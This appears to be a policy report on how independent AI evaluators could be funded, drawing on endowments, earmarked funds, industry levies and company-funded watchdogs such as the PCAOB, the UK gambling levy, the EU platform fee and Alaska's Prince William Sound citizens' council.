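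When funding has to be renewed, a government can stop supporting a tester whose work has become poor or irrelevant, whereas an endowed tester can carry on for decades. Stiftung Warentest is still accountable to its readers, who can cancel their subscriptions, but an AI evaluator funded entirely by an endowment would have no such check. Regular outside reviews, like those of Germany's Leibniz institutes, could provide one if the reviewers published their findings and had no power over the endowment.

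The Austrian state is only an "extraordinary" member of the VKI, with a vote on a limited range of questions, because the European and worldwide federations of consumer groups would not accept the VKI as a non-governmental organisation if the state were a full member. Many state-funded bodies lack this protection from state control. An international association of AI evaluators could set a similar condition, which would give governments a reason to limit their role in the evaluators they fund.

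### Capital from selling state companies

A state without rich donors may still receive large one-off sums. When West Germany privatised the steel and engineering group Salzgitter, parliament used the proceeds, about 2.5 billion marks, to set up the German Federal Environmental Foundation (DBU) in 1990. The DBU funds environmental projects, many of them in small and medium-sized companies. The federal government appoints its trustees, but the trustees decide how to spend the returns, and no minister can withhold the next year's income.

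The DBU's capital reached €3 billion for the first time in 2025, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *DBU-Stiftungskapital erstmals drei Milliarden Euro/Finanzbilanz 2025* (2026). Governments have not taken money from it. In 2024 the foundation received a further €400 million for marine conservation from the state's auctions of offshore wind farm sites.

In *Philanthropication thru Privatization* (2014), Lester Salamon, an American scholar of non-profit organisations, identified more than 500 foundations, in Germany and elsewhere, whose capital came from the sale or conversion of public or semi-public assets. They include the Volkswagen Foundation, which funds research in Germany, and dozens of Italian foundations that emerged from savings bank reform in the 1990s. Salamon argued that governments should set aside part of the proceeds from any privatisation, because citizens are more likely to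 accept a sale if they see a lasting benefit.

The Italian cases show two risks to such an endowment, political control and concentrated investment. In 2001 the national government tried to give local and regional authorities control of the foundations' boards, but the Constitutional Court blocked this in 2003, ruling that the foundations were private bodies. The foundation in Siena kept most of its wealth in shares of the bank it came from, Monte dei Paschi, and lost nearly all of it when the bank got into trouble after 2008. An AI evaluator should avoid a similar concentration in AI shares, both because it would create a conflict of interest and because a fall in those shares could destroy much of the endowment.

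An endowment's legal form matters at least as much as where its money comes from. Florida put part of its 1990s settlement with tobacco companies into an endowment for the health of children and elderly people. The endowment was a state account rather than a separate foundation, so lawmakers could draw on it when revenue fell after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2021 they closed it and moved the remaining money to the state's general reserve.

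Privatisation is also a limited source, because many governments have already sold their most valuable companies and finance ministries will have other plans for whatever remains. But an endowment for an AI evaluator would need only a small part of a large sale. A government with nothing to sell can borrow the capital. It then pays interest every year instead of a grant, possibly at a similar cost, but a later minister cannot punish the evaluator by stopping the interest payments.

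### How large an endowment must be

The capital an evaluator needs is its annual cost divided by the share of the capital it can spend each year without running down its value:

**K = C ÷ r**

- **K** is the capital.
- **C** is the annual cost.
- **r** is the sustainable payout rate, which is roughly the return on investments, after fees, minus the rate at which costs rise.

The DBU earned €119 million after administrative costs in 2025, about 4 per cent of its capital, according to *Vermögensanlage*, the financial part of its annual report. It kept back €68 million to offset inflation, which left €51 million to spend, or 1.7 per cent of its capital. This figure is cautious because the DBU must hold at least half its capital in interest-bearing securities and no more than 24 per cent in shares, apart from those in its specialised funds, and because its accounts leave out some gains on unsold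 investments. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, which is harder to sustain indefinitely.

METR's 2024 spending of $8.2 million is a useful benchmark for a specialist evaluator.

| Payout rate | Capital for a $1 million team | Capital for an evaluator of METR's size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (the DBU in 2025) | $59 million | $482 million |
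| 3% | $33 million | $273 million |
| 4% | $25 million | $205 million |
| 5% | $20 million | $164 million |

With annual withdrawals of 3 per cent, Britain's AI Security Institute would have needed an endowment of about £2.2 billion to support its January 2026 budget of £66 million a year. Endowments therefore suit a small independent body better than a national laboratory.

The table probably understates the endowment an AI evaluator needs, because the evaluator's costs are likely to grow faster than consumer prices. Suppose the capital earns 5 per cent a year. If costs rise by 2 per cent a year, the evaluator can spend 3 per cent of the capital, and covering METR's budget requires $273 million. If salaries and computing push cost growth up to 4 per cent, it can spend only 1 per cent and needs $820 million. If costs rise as fast as the investments grow, no endowment is large enough to cover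 them indefinitely.

A fund that the evaluator spends over a fixed period is much cheaper than a permanent endowment and, for many countries, a more realistic target. If investment returns exceed the growth of costs by two percentage points, about $74 million would support an evaluator of METR's size for ten years. The evaluator would then need new money, and its staff would start to worry about that some years earlier. But nobody knows what kind of AI testing will be useful in 2050, and a ten-year fund would outlast at least one change of government in most democracies.

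### Fines, refunds and earmarked taxes

Governments can also write a rule that supplies money continuously. Funds in Brazil, India and Thailand have done this for decades, with different results.

#### Brazil

A 1985 law on collective lawsuits created Brazil's fund for diffuse rights, which are rights held by the public at large, such as the right to a clean environment. When a court orders a company to pay for harm to the environment, consumers or cultural heritage, and no individual victim can claim the money, the money goes to the fund. Fines from the competition authority have supplied much of the fund's income. A council at the Ministry of Justice chooses which projects to fund. Federal bodies hold most of the council's seats, and civil society groups hold three.

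For years the government let only a small fraction of the income reach projects. The law reserved the money for particular purposes, so the finance ministry could not spend it on roads or pensions. But unspent money still improved the government's budget balance, which gave officials a reason to freeze it. Federal prosecutors eventually went to court to stop the practice. A law that earmarks money for an evaluator should therefore also set a deadline for the government to pay it out.

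Income from fines is also irregular, because it depends on a few large cases. An evaluator would do better to invest the money from a large fine than to hire staff on the assumption that another will follow. It should not receive fines that result from its own reports, because it would then profit from finding fault.

#### India

India's Consumer Welfare Fund receives tax refunds that would otherwise be a windfall for manufacturers. When a manufacturer pays too much tax but has already passed the cost on to customers, the customers deserve the refund but are usually impossible to trace. Since 1991, the law has directed such refunds to the fund, which spends them on promoting consumers' interests.

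This source of funding is politically easy because it requires no new tax and nobody can show a better claim to the money. The consumer group VOICE has used grants from the fund for independent tests comparing products. Some of the money has gone into permanent funds in Indian states, which spend only the interest.

The government controls the fund more tightly than its source would suggest. The Department of Consumer Affairs runs it, a committee of officials chooses the recipients, and spending has to fit the department's annual budget. If a minister disliked an evaluator's work, the committee could turn down its next application, without anyone having to seize the fund. To provide stable support, India would have to use the refunds to endow an evaluator outside the department.

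#### Thailand

The Thai Health Promotion Foundation (ThaiHealth) has the strongest claim to its income. A 2001 law requires companies that sell alcohol and tobacco to pay a 2 per cent surcharge on their excise tax. The money goes to ThaiHealth without a yearly vote in parliament and has amounted to about 4 billion baht a year, or more than $100 million. Less than a tenth of this would pay for an evaluator of METR's size.

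ThaiHealth uses the surcharge to discourage smoking and drinking, so its income would shrink if it were very successful. The companies that pay the surcharge have no say over how ThaiHealth spends it, which avoids one danger of payments by a regulated industry. The prime minister chairs the board, however, so politicians can influence the spending.

In 2015, under a military government, state auditors questioned whether some of ThaiHealth's grants fell within its mandate, and the authorities held up payments to many projects. In January 2016 the junta's leader used his emergency powers to remove seven board members. The surcharge continued to bring in money throughout, but groups still had to wait for their grants.

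No statute could have stopped a junta that ruled by decree, but where courts can restrain ministers, the law could protect the board as well as the income. Parliament, universities and the courts could each appoint some of the board's members for staggered terms, and a minister could remove members only for proven misconduct.

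## Compulsory levies on the industry

A levy is a compulsory payment that companies in an industry make under a set rule and for a stated purpose, such as Thailand's surcharge on alcohol and tobacco. A levy on AI developers would charge the companies whose products need testing, and a developer could not reduce its own payment by complaining about an evaluator's report. It could still press politicians to lower the rate or cut the evaluator's budget. How well the funding withstands that pressure depends on the levy's design.

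### Four choices and a formula

The designers of a levy have to decide who pays, on what base and at what rate, who collects the money, and who controls the spending. Five existing schemes differ on these points.

| Scheme | Who pays | Base and rate | Who collects | Who controls spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US audit overseer (PCAOB) | Mainly listed companies | Share of the approved budget, by market value | The PCAOB | The PCAOB, with the stock market regulator's approval |
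| UK advertising watchdog (ASA) | Advertisers | 0.1% of most spending on advertising space | Two separate finance boards | The ASA, within the money the boards provide |
| UK gambling levy | Licensed gambling companies | 0.1% to 1.1%, mostly of what they keep after paying winners | The gambling regulator | A research funder and health bodies |
| Italian drug-promotion charge | Drug companies | 5% of spending on promotion to doctors | The medicines agency | The medicines agency |
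| EU platform fee | The largest online platforms and search engines | Share of estimated costs, by number of users | The European Commission | The European Commission |

The American and EU schemes start from a budget and divide it among the companies:

**F = (b ÷ T) × A**

- **F** is one company's fee.
- **b** is that company's part of the base, such as its users or its market value.
- **T** is the total base of all the companies that pay.
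- **A** is the approved budget.

Suppose a country approves $10 million for AI evaluation and charges developers in proportion to their local revenue, which totals $2 billion. A developer with local revenue of $500 million pays a quarter of the budget, or $2.5 million. If every developer's revenue halves the next year, the bills stay the same.

The other three schemes fix a rate, r, and charge each company **r × b**. At 0.5 per cent, the same developer would also pay $2.5 million in the first year. But if the whole industry's revenue halved, the evaluator's income would fall from $10 million to $5 million. A fixed rate makes a company's bill easier to predict than a fixed budget does, but makes the evaluator's income harder to predict.

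### The audit overseer and its overseer

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. Most of its money comes from the audit firms' clients. Listed companies owe $280.3 million of the $306 million fee for 2026, and brokers and dealers owe the rest, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. A listed company with 0.1 per cent of the total market value used to divide the fee would pay about $280,000.

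Listed companies find it hard to avoid the fee that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, because an auditor cannot give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company whose payment is overdue. An AI law could similarly make payment a condition of selling a model. The fines the board collects fund scholarships for accounting students rather than the board itself.

Congress does not vote on the PCAOB's budget each year, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, must approve both the budget and the fee. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) shows how much influence this gives it. The law requires only that the fee not exceed the PCAOB's recoverable expenses, but the SEC also gives guidance before the PCAOB drafts its budget, then reviews a preliminary version and responds by letter before the PCAOB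 adopts it. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, the SEC has also been able to dismiss PCAOB members without showing misconduct.

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the Senate's rules for budget bills kept the measure out of the final law. In July the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins. In January 2026 the SEC approved a PCAOB budget of $362 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before, and cut the pay of the chair by 52 per cent and of the other members by 42 per cent, according to CFO Dive. The fee that funds the PCAOB fell by almost a fifth. Atkins likened the fee to a tax on public companies, in a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026).

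In August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also proposed dropping some 2024 quality-control rules, including one requiring the largest audit firms to employ an outside expert to assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In November the board adopted a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needed SEC approval (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

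The SEC may not have been punishing the PCAOB for its findings. Thomson Reuters points out that the SEC's own staff had shrunk by 15 per cent since early 2025. The PCAOB's old salaries were also generous. Its chair earned about $673,000, and a 52 per cent cut leaves about $323,000, which is within the range that METR advertises for a tester. Still, the levy protected the PCAOB only from the yearly contest for tax money, not from the SEC, which approves its budget and appoints its board. The president's budget office also has some control, because it applies automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB. For 2026 the board had to hold back $20.6 million, even though the money came from companies.

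An AI levy would be safer if the law set the evaluator's budget for several years, with a yearly increase to cover rising costs, and let the overseeing ministry reject only unlawful spending. This would make it harder to cut waste, so the national audit office should be able to inspect the evaluator's accounts.

### Hiding the payers from the watchdog

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules on whether advertisements are misleading, harmful or offensive. Advertisers pay 0.1 per cent of the cost of most advertising space and 0.2 per cent on some direct mail. Advertising agencies usually add the charge to their clients' bills and pass it to one of two finance boards, one for broadcast advertising and one for everything else. The boards give the ASA the money but do not tell it who paid or how much, so staff judging a complaint cannot favour a generous contributor or punish a company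 that refused to pay.

The ASA's levy is voluntary in law, so companies can refuse to pay it, although the industry treats it as a normal cost of advertising. Keeping payers anonymous matters more in a voluntary scheme, where a watchdog might fear losing a particular payer. Anonymity also works best with thousands of payers. If five AI developers funded an evaluator and one stopped, the evaluator could probably guess which one from how much its income fell.

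A compulsory levy solves this problem differently, because even if the evaluator knows what each developer paid, it also knows that the developer must pay again next year. A separate collector would still help, because the evaluator would not have to chase unpaid bills from a company whose cooperation it needs for a test. The collector should be independent of the industry. Representatives of advertisers, agencies and media companies sit on the ASA's finance boards, so the industry collectively retains influence over the ASA's income, even though no single advertiser has much.

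### From gambling donations to a gambling levy

Until 2025, Britain's Gambling Commission required gambling companies to donate every year to organisations that studied, prevented or treated gambling harm. Companies chose the recipient and the amount. Most of the money went through the charity GambleAware, which funded research and treatment.

The Gambling Commission told ministers that larger donations alone would not fix this system. It wanted companies to contribute fairly, the total to be predictable and match the need, and the recipients to be independent and look independent. The House of Lords debated the last point when it considered the levy in February 2025 (Hansard, 2025). Baroness Armstrong, a former GambleAware trustee, called it an insult to suggest that the industry had controlled her, and said she could not remember meeting anyone from the industry since 2005. But she accepted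 that the accusation had become too widespread for GambleAware to continue in its role. An AI evaluator that depended on developers' donations could lose its credibility in the same way, even if the donations never influenced its findings.

The compulsory gambling levy began in April 2025. It is charged mainly on gross gambling yield, roughly the money companies keep after paying winners. GamCare's *The Statutory Levy*, an explainer from a treatment charity, gives the rates as first proposed, and the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* gives the final ones.

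| Type of gambling | First proposed | Final rate |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 1% | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Bingo halls and adult arcades | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Charity and local lotteries | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Small payers got some concessions. Bookmakers at racecourses pay 0.2 per cent, pool betting companies pay 0.1 per cent, and any company that would owe less than £10 pays nothing. Companies that refuse to pay risk losing their licences.

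Britain's gambling levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, well above the original aim of £90 million to £100 million. Half goes to treatment, 30 per cent to prevention and 20 per cent to research. The research share, nearly £24 million, is more than three times what METR spent in 2024. Most of it goes to UKRI, which runs the research councils. The same arrangement could fund AI evaluation, with a regulator collecting the money from developers and a research funder choosing the projects, so that neither ministers nor developers chose the evaluators.

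Spending started slowly. Companies had to pay by October 2025, but voluntary groups in England could not receive prevention grants until the following April, according to a ministerial statement (Hansard, 2025). Armstrong had warned that the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, the part of the health department in charge of prevention in England, had only three people left. The office later committed £12 million to local councils for 2026–27 and set aside the same amount for the following year (SBC News, *OHID commits £12m local councils to reduce gambling harms*, 2026). By November 2026 its prevention fund had named 40 recipients (Tupikova, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*, 2026). GamCare kept £16 million in reserve to protect its services during the change to the levy (SBC News, *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy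 transition*, 2026).

Few AI evaluators have reserves on that scale. A government that replaced donations with a levy would need to hire grant-making staff before the donations stopped, or it could lose the evaluators it meant to support.

### Paying for the trials that companies avoid

Italy has used a levy to offset the bias in company-sponsored drug trials. Since 2003 the law has required drug companies to pay 5 per cent of what they spend each year on promotion to doctors, excluding salaries, into a fund at the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA). Half the fund pays for drugs for rare diseases and for promising treatments not yet on the market. The other half pays for independent research and for information about medicines.

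AIFA can fund trials that manufacturers have little reason to run, such as those testing whether patients could manage with less of a drug. Its Short-HER trial compared nine weeks of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab with the usual year in more than 1,200 women. The trial did not show that nine weeks was as effective, but only about a third as many patients on the shorter course had heart problems.

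The charge also has weaknesses. Companies report their own promotional spending and can pay less by describing promotion as something else. Companies pay every year, but after 2009 AIFA left gaps of several years between its calls for research proposals, too long for a specialist evaluator to keep its staff.

### The EU's fee on large platforms

The closest existing model for an AI levy is the supervisory fee in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms. Under the DSA, the European Commission supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and charges their owners for this supervision. Many of these companies are American or Chinese, so the EU already charges foreign companies for supervision based on local use.

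The Commission estimates its costs for the following year and divides them among services in proportion to their average monthly users in the EU. A company's total fee cannot exceed 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income in the previous year. According to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 2.3.2023* (2023), the cap reflects a company's general ability to pay. The cap is based on the accounts of the whole corporate group, so a company cannot lower its fee by moving profits between subsidiaries.

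A company that made a loss pays nothing, and the others cover its share. Suppose supervision costs €3 million and there are three services, each with a different owner.

| Service | Monthly EU users | Share of the cost by users | Fee if A's owner made a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 million | €1.5 million | €0 |
| B | 100 million | €1 million | €2 million |
| C | 50 million | €0.5 million | €1 million |

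The fees of B and C double if their owners' profits are at least €4 billion and €2 billion respectively. If profits were lower, the cap would keep the fees from doubling, and the Commission might not recover its full costs. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, complained in 2024 that some companies with many users paid nothing while others paid a disproportionate amount.

This rule would be a serious flaw in a levy on AI developers. *Explaining VLOSE* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT, with 159 million users in the EU, as a very large search engine in August 2026. The law therefore covers one of the most widely used AI products, but OpenAI has made heavy losses during its growth and would owe nothing after a loss-making year. A levy on AI developers should be based on revenue, users or computing, and any cap should be a share of revenue.

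The fee has nevertheless raised useful sums. The Commission charged €58.2 million for its work in 2025 (Euronews, 2025), up from €45 million for 2024 (Bertuzzi, *Largest online platforms charged EUR58 million for EU digital rules supervision*, 2025). Meta put its own fee for 2024 at €11 million (Brussels Signal, *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees*, 2025), about a quarter of the total.

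According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), supervision in 2025 cost €42.56 million and took the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff. The Commission spent less than it had charged, partly because it recruited staff later than planned, and the rules require it to deduct any surplus from a later bill. It also bought outside help, including nine service contracts worth €3.54 million for expertise on subjects such as financial scams and the protection of minors. An AI regulator could similarly use fee income to hire independent evaluators.

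#### The 2025 ruling

Meta, TikTok and Google all went to court over their fees. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release, explains that the Commission had attached its method of counting users to the individual decisions. Because the method was essential to the fee, the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a general regulation that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

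The court found no error in the duty to pay. It kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly and issue new decisions. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court also suggested an easy repair, adding the method to the existing 2023 regulation. The deadline for an appeal was two months and ten days, so without one the Commission had until about 20 November 2026 to replace the decisions. In October 2026, *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) still listed the yearly fee among the duties of the largest platforms.

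The judges did not rule on the companies' broader complaint, that the Commission had unfairly used data from outside firms to count users (Tar and Newman, 2025, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*). Counting the users of an AI model would be harder still, because many people use it through another company's app. A legislature that wants a levy to survive in court should write the counting method into the law from the start and specify whose data will settle disputes.

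### An AI fund at 0.05 per cent of capital spending

Writing in Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund. Leading developers might each contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, mostly on data centres and chips. With capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion each, they would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, about as much as a large American company pays for its financial audit.

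The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, an arrangement that contributed to more honest reports in Gujarat. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, and evaluators would have to change clients after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

Capital spending has since grown so much that the range is out of date. In February 2026, Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet (Google's owner) $175–185 billion, and Meta $115–135 billion. The table uses the midpoints of the forecast ranges and compares the proposed rate with a levy that raises a fixed $50 million.

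| Company | Forecast capital spending, 2026 | Payment at 0.05% | Share of a $50 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $100 million | $20 million |
| Alphabet | $180 billion | $90 million | $18 million |
| Meta | $125 billion | $63 million | $12 million |
| **Total** | **$505 billion** | **$253 million** | **$50 million** |

A levy of 0.05 per cent on three companies' forecast spending would pay for about 30 evaluators of METR's size. This is an upper limit, because the forecasts include Amazon's warehouses and other spending that has little to do with general-purpose AI. A field with a few hundred specialists could not spend even half that sum well at first. A levy of 0.01 per cent would raise $50 million, enough for six evaluators of that size.

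Capital spending is also an awkward base for a levy because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing. Rent doesn't count as capital spending, so a developer could train a frontier model and owe very little, while Amazon would pay for data centres it built for other companies' models. A levy on the cost of the computing each developer uses, whether owned or rented, would be fairer. The law would have to charge only the owner or only the tenant to avoid taxing the same chips twice.

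The more basic weakness is that contributions to the proposed fund would be voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. A developer that disliked the fund's choice of evaluator could stop contributing, and one that never joined would still benefit from public trust in the industry. A statutory levy would remove both problems. It would also reduce the risk that competition authorities object to rivals agreeing on a joint payment. That risk is one reason for having an independent non-profit run the fund.

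### Lobbying, slumps and foreign developers

Companies will lobby over any charge they have to pay. In July 2025 the European Commission declined to propose a supervisory fee for its other main law on large technology companies, the Digital Markets Act, although Germany and some members of the European Parliament wanted one (Pakistan Today, *EU drops plan to levy oversight fees on big tech*, 2025). The EU's AI Act has no such fee either. A levy is probably easiest to include when parliament first passes a law, before companies have budgeted for supervision without one.

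But lobbying does not always succeed. Britain's gambling companies ended up with slightly higher main rates than the government first proposed. Britain also has an older levy on bookmakers, which supports horse racing and takes 10 per cent of their gross profits above £500,000 on British races. The government recently reviewed the rate and left it unchanged, according to Gaming Intelligence, and the levy raised £108 million in its latest year. But the racing industry can defend that levy, and AI evaluators have few such allies.

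The budget formula gives some protection because exempting one company raises the others' bills, which gives them a reason to object, as Meta did about loss-making platforms. The companies still share an interest in a smaller total budget, so the law most needs to protect the size of that budget.

A second objection is that a levy's income depends on how well the industry does. *Britain's gambling market grows to £17.46 billion in FY2026* (Dawson, 2026) reports that Britain's gambling yield rose by 4.4 per cent in the year to March 2026. If the mix of gambling stayed the same, the levy would raise about £125 million in its second year. AI spending is far less steady. An evaluator funded by a fixed-rate levy might hire staff during a boom and lay them off in the slump that followed, although the models already in use would be no safer.

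A fixed budget avoids most of this problem because the levy rate rises when the base shrinks. But if half the payers went bankrupt, the rest might not accept a doubled bill. The evaluator could also average the base over three years and build a reserve of one year's costs while the industry is growing. Britain's gambling levy also provides some warning of a fall in revenue, because each September's bill uses figures for the year that ended in March.

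The hardest case is a country with no frontier developer, because it can charge foreign companies only for their local business. Meta's €11 million EU fee came to about two cents per user, as Facebook and Instagram had roughly half a billion monthly EU users between them. In a country with 10 million users of AI models, the same rate would raise €200,000, less than the lowest salary METR advertises for a tester. Ten cents per user would raise €1 million, and about 70 cents would pay for an evaluator of METR's size.

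These sums are small compared with a $20 monthly subscription, but most users in poorer countries pay nothing. A charge on local revenue would suit these countries better, because a developer with millions of free users and little income might otherwise restrict its service. Many governments already require foreign companies to register for value added tax on digital sales, and could use the same records to collect a levy.

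Some developers would escape a levy. In the Lords debate on the gambling levy, Lord Watts warned that offshore gambling was growing fast and that the new rules would not affect it. An AI developer that lets people download its model for free may have no local office, customers or revenue to charge.

A small country also has to consider the US government's reaction. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on the revenue of large digital companies the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. A fee that only recovers the cost of testing and applies to companies of every nationality is easier to defend than a general tax, but the US government might still object. Several countries could reduce the risk by setting up a shared evaluator and charging the same fee, since a developer would find it harder to withdraw from all of them.

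A country could instead charge domestic companies that rely on AI, such as banks, insurers and telephone companies. The PCAOB's fee similarly falls mainly on listed companies, whose investors benefit from better audits. Domestic companies cannot easily leave, and they would want to know about a model's faults before building their services on it. However, they did not create the risks and could reasonably object that the developers were not paying.

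## Watchdogs that companies fund under binding agreements

A country that cannot tax a whole industry may still have leverage over one company. It can make a permit or a lawsuit settlement conditional on the company funding a watchdog to monitor it. The agreement sets the annual payment, specifies who appoints the watchdog's board, gives the watchdog access to sites or records, and bars the company from controlling it. The company pays for its own scrutiny, as it does in a company-paid audit, but it cannot switch to a more lenient watchdog the following year.

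Environmental regulators have used such agreements for decades. An Alaskan council that watches oil tankers has the strongest legal protection, and its published accounts show how the arrangement works.

### The citizens' council in Prince William Sound

In 1986 Rick Steiner, a marine conservation professor, asked the Alyeska Pipeline Service Company to accept a citizens' advisory group. Alyeska, which oil companies own, runs the trans-Alaska pipeline and the tanker terminal at Valdez. Alyeska declined, and industry lobbying defeated a related bill in the state legislature in January 1988. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. When fishermen demanded an oversight group that June, Alyeska's president agreed the same day, according to the timeline in *Stories from a citizens' council* (2015). The resulting group, the Prince William Sound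 Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC), produced that oral history.

The council and Alyeska signed a contract in February 1990. It guarantees the council yearly funding and access to Alyeska's facilities, and denies Alyeska "any degree of control over the formation or operation of the corporation", as quoted in PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska*. The funding began at $2 million a year. In the year to June 2025 it was $4,277,712, or 97 per cent of the council's revenue, according to PWSRCAC's *Financial Statements*. That amount is about half of what METR spent in 2024.

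Congress gave the contract legal force six months after it was signed. Oil companies need government approval for their spill response plans, and under the U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*, that approval lasts only while the council is funded. If Alyeska stopped paying, it would save about $4 million a year but put the whole tanker trade at risk.

The law allowed two versions of the council. In one, local governments would choose seven of the 13 voting members, and Alaska's governor would choose the other six from lists of nominees. In the other, Alyeska would sign a contract with the existing citizens' group for the life of the pipeline, and the US president would certify each year that the group represented local communities and served the law's purposes. Alyeska and the group already had a contract, so they used the second version. The council's 19 member organisations,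 which include towns, fishing groups, Alaska Native organisations and environmental groups, each appoint their own representatives to its board. Government agencies have non-voting seats, and Alyeska has no seat.

The council publishes unwelcome findings. In 2023, after current and former Alyeska employees raised concerns, it released a study by the lawyer Billie Garde that found unacceptable safety risks at the terminal. Alyeska responded by hiring an outside auditor and improving training and documentation, according to PWSRCAC's *2025 Recertification Evaluation* (2025). Alaska's two senators asked Congress's audit office to examine the government's oversight of the pipeline. Another study estimated how much vapour had escaped from storage tanks after snow and ice broke their vents in 2022. Alyeska disputes that study but had not specified its objections by November 2025.

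But the council can only advise, and its advice can take years to have an effect. Investigations between 2014 and 2017 found cracks and holes in the liners that are supposed to catch oil if a storage tank leaks. The state regulator has given Alyeska until November 2028 to finish inspecting the liners. The council has also asked for Alyeska's report on an August 2023 fire at the terminal, and more than two years later it had not received a copy. Access to a site evidently does not guarantee access to documents, so an agreement for an AI evaluator would need to list the models, logs and incident reports that the developer must hand over, and set deadlines.

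### How a payer can still apply pressure

Alyeska can challenge how the council spends its money. In 2005 it refused to approve a $25,000 contract for a study of the oil industry's profits in Alaska, according to Nelson's *Prince William Sound RCAC sues Alyeska* (Petroleum News, 2005). The council sued, arguing that profits affected environmental safety. Alyeska accepted that the council could do the study but objected to paying for it, Nelson reported.

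The council may use other money for work outside the contract, but in 2025 its other cash income was only about $100,000, nearly all of it interest. A payer that can define the watchdog's subject can therefore block a study without cutting the total budget. An AI developer might argue, for example, that an evaluator hired to test for cyberattacks should not study the developer's commercial incentives to release a model early. The agreement could define the subject broadly and send disputes to an arbitrator, who would have to decide within weeks.

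Alyeska also has the right to audit the council's performance of the contract. An audit for the 2010 financial year ended in a settlement that requires the council's managers to check its compliance every year and report to the board (PWSRCAC, 2024). Alyeska pays $4 million a year, so it is reasonable for it to want audits, but an audit by the company under scrutiny can take up staff time and may discourage spending on controversial work. An independent accountant could carry out the audits instead.

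Alyeska and the council renegotiate the funding every three years. In between, the payment rises with local inflation. The law allows other changes only by mutual consent, so Alyeska has limited power to punish the council with a cut, but it can refuse an increase. The 2025 payment was 2.1 times the original sum, while US consumer prices had risen to about 2.4 times their earlier level. An AI evaluator's costs are likely to rise faster than consumer prices, so its funding would probably fall further behind on the same terms.

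Congress wrote a better rule for a sister council in Cook Inlet, also in Alaska. The law originally capped that council's funding at $1 million a year, but in 2014 Congress replaced the cap with a minimum of $1.4 million. The law for Prince William Sound still describes its council's $2 million, before inflation, as a maximum. A minimum protects a watchdog from a payer that wants to shrink it, and leaves room for its funding to grow.

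Alyeska pays the council in advance, half around the start of July and half around the start of January, so late payment is less of a problem in Alaska than under the British AI grants that pay in arrears. The council also had net assets of $1.6 million in June 2025, enough to cover about four and a half months of spending.

The government has some influence too. The Coast Guard, which now handles the yearly certification, asks in its questionnaire whether the council is working to build "cooperation rather than confrontation" with industry and government. The question has a basis in the law, since Congress hoped that citizens' councils would reduce mistrust. But a watchdog whose legal status depends on the answer has a reason to soften its tone. Certification of an AI evaluator should cover its competence, finances and freedom from conflicts of interest, but not its relations with the developer.

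### A diamond mine with several owners

Ekati, a diamond mine in Canada's Northwest Territories, shows what happens to an agreement when the company changes. The Canadian government required the mine's developer, BHP, to negotiate an environmental agreement before it approved the mine in the 1990s. That agreement created a watchdog, the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency, which dates from 5 February 1997, according to the Yellowknife Community Foundation. The mine's owner pays well under C$1 million a year to fund it.

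The agency has seven directors. Four Indigenous organisations appoint one each, and the federal government, the territorial government and the mine's owner jointly appoint the other three, according to the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency. No director may work for the owner or either government. The owner therefore has a say in only three appointments, and both governments must agree to those. The agency reviews the mine's environmental reports and plans, and has used this role to oppose the owner. When the owner sought permission for a large new pit, Jay, the agency pressed for stronger protection of caribou than the owner had offered.

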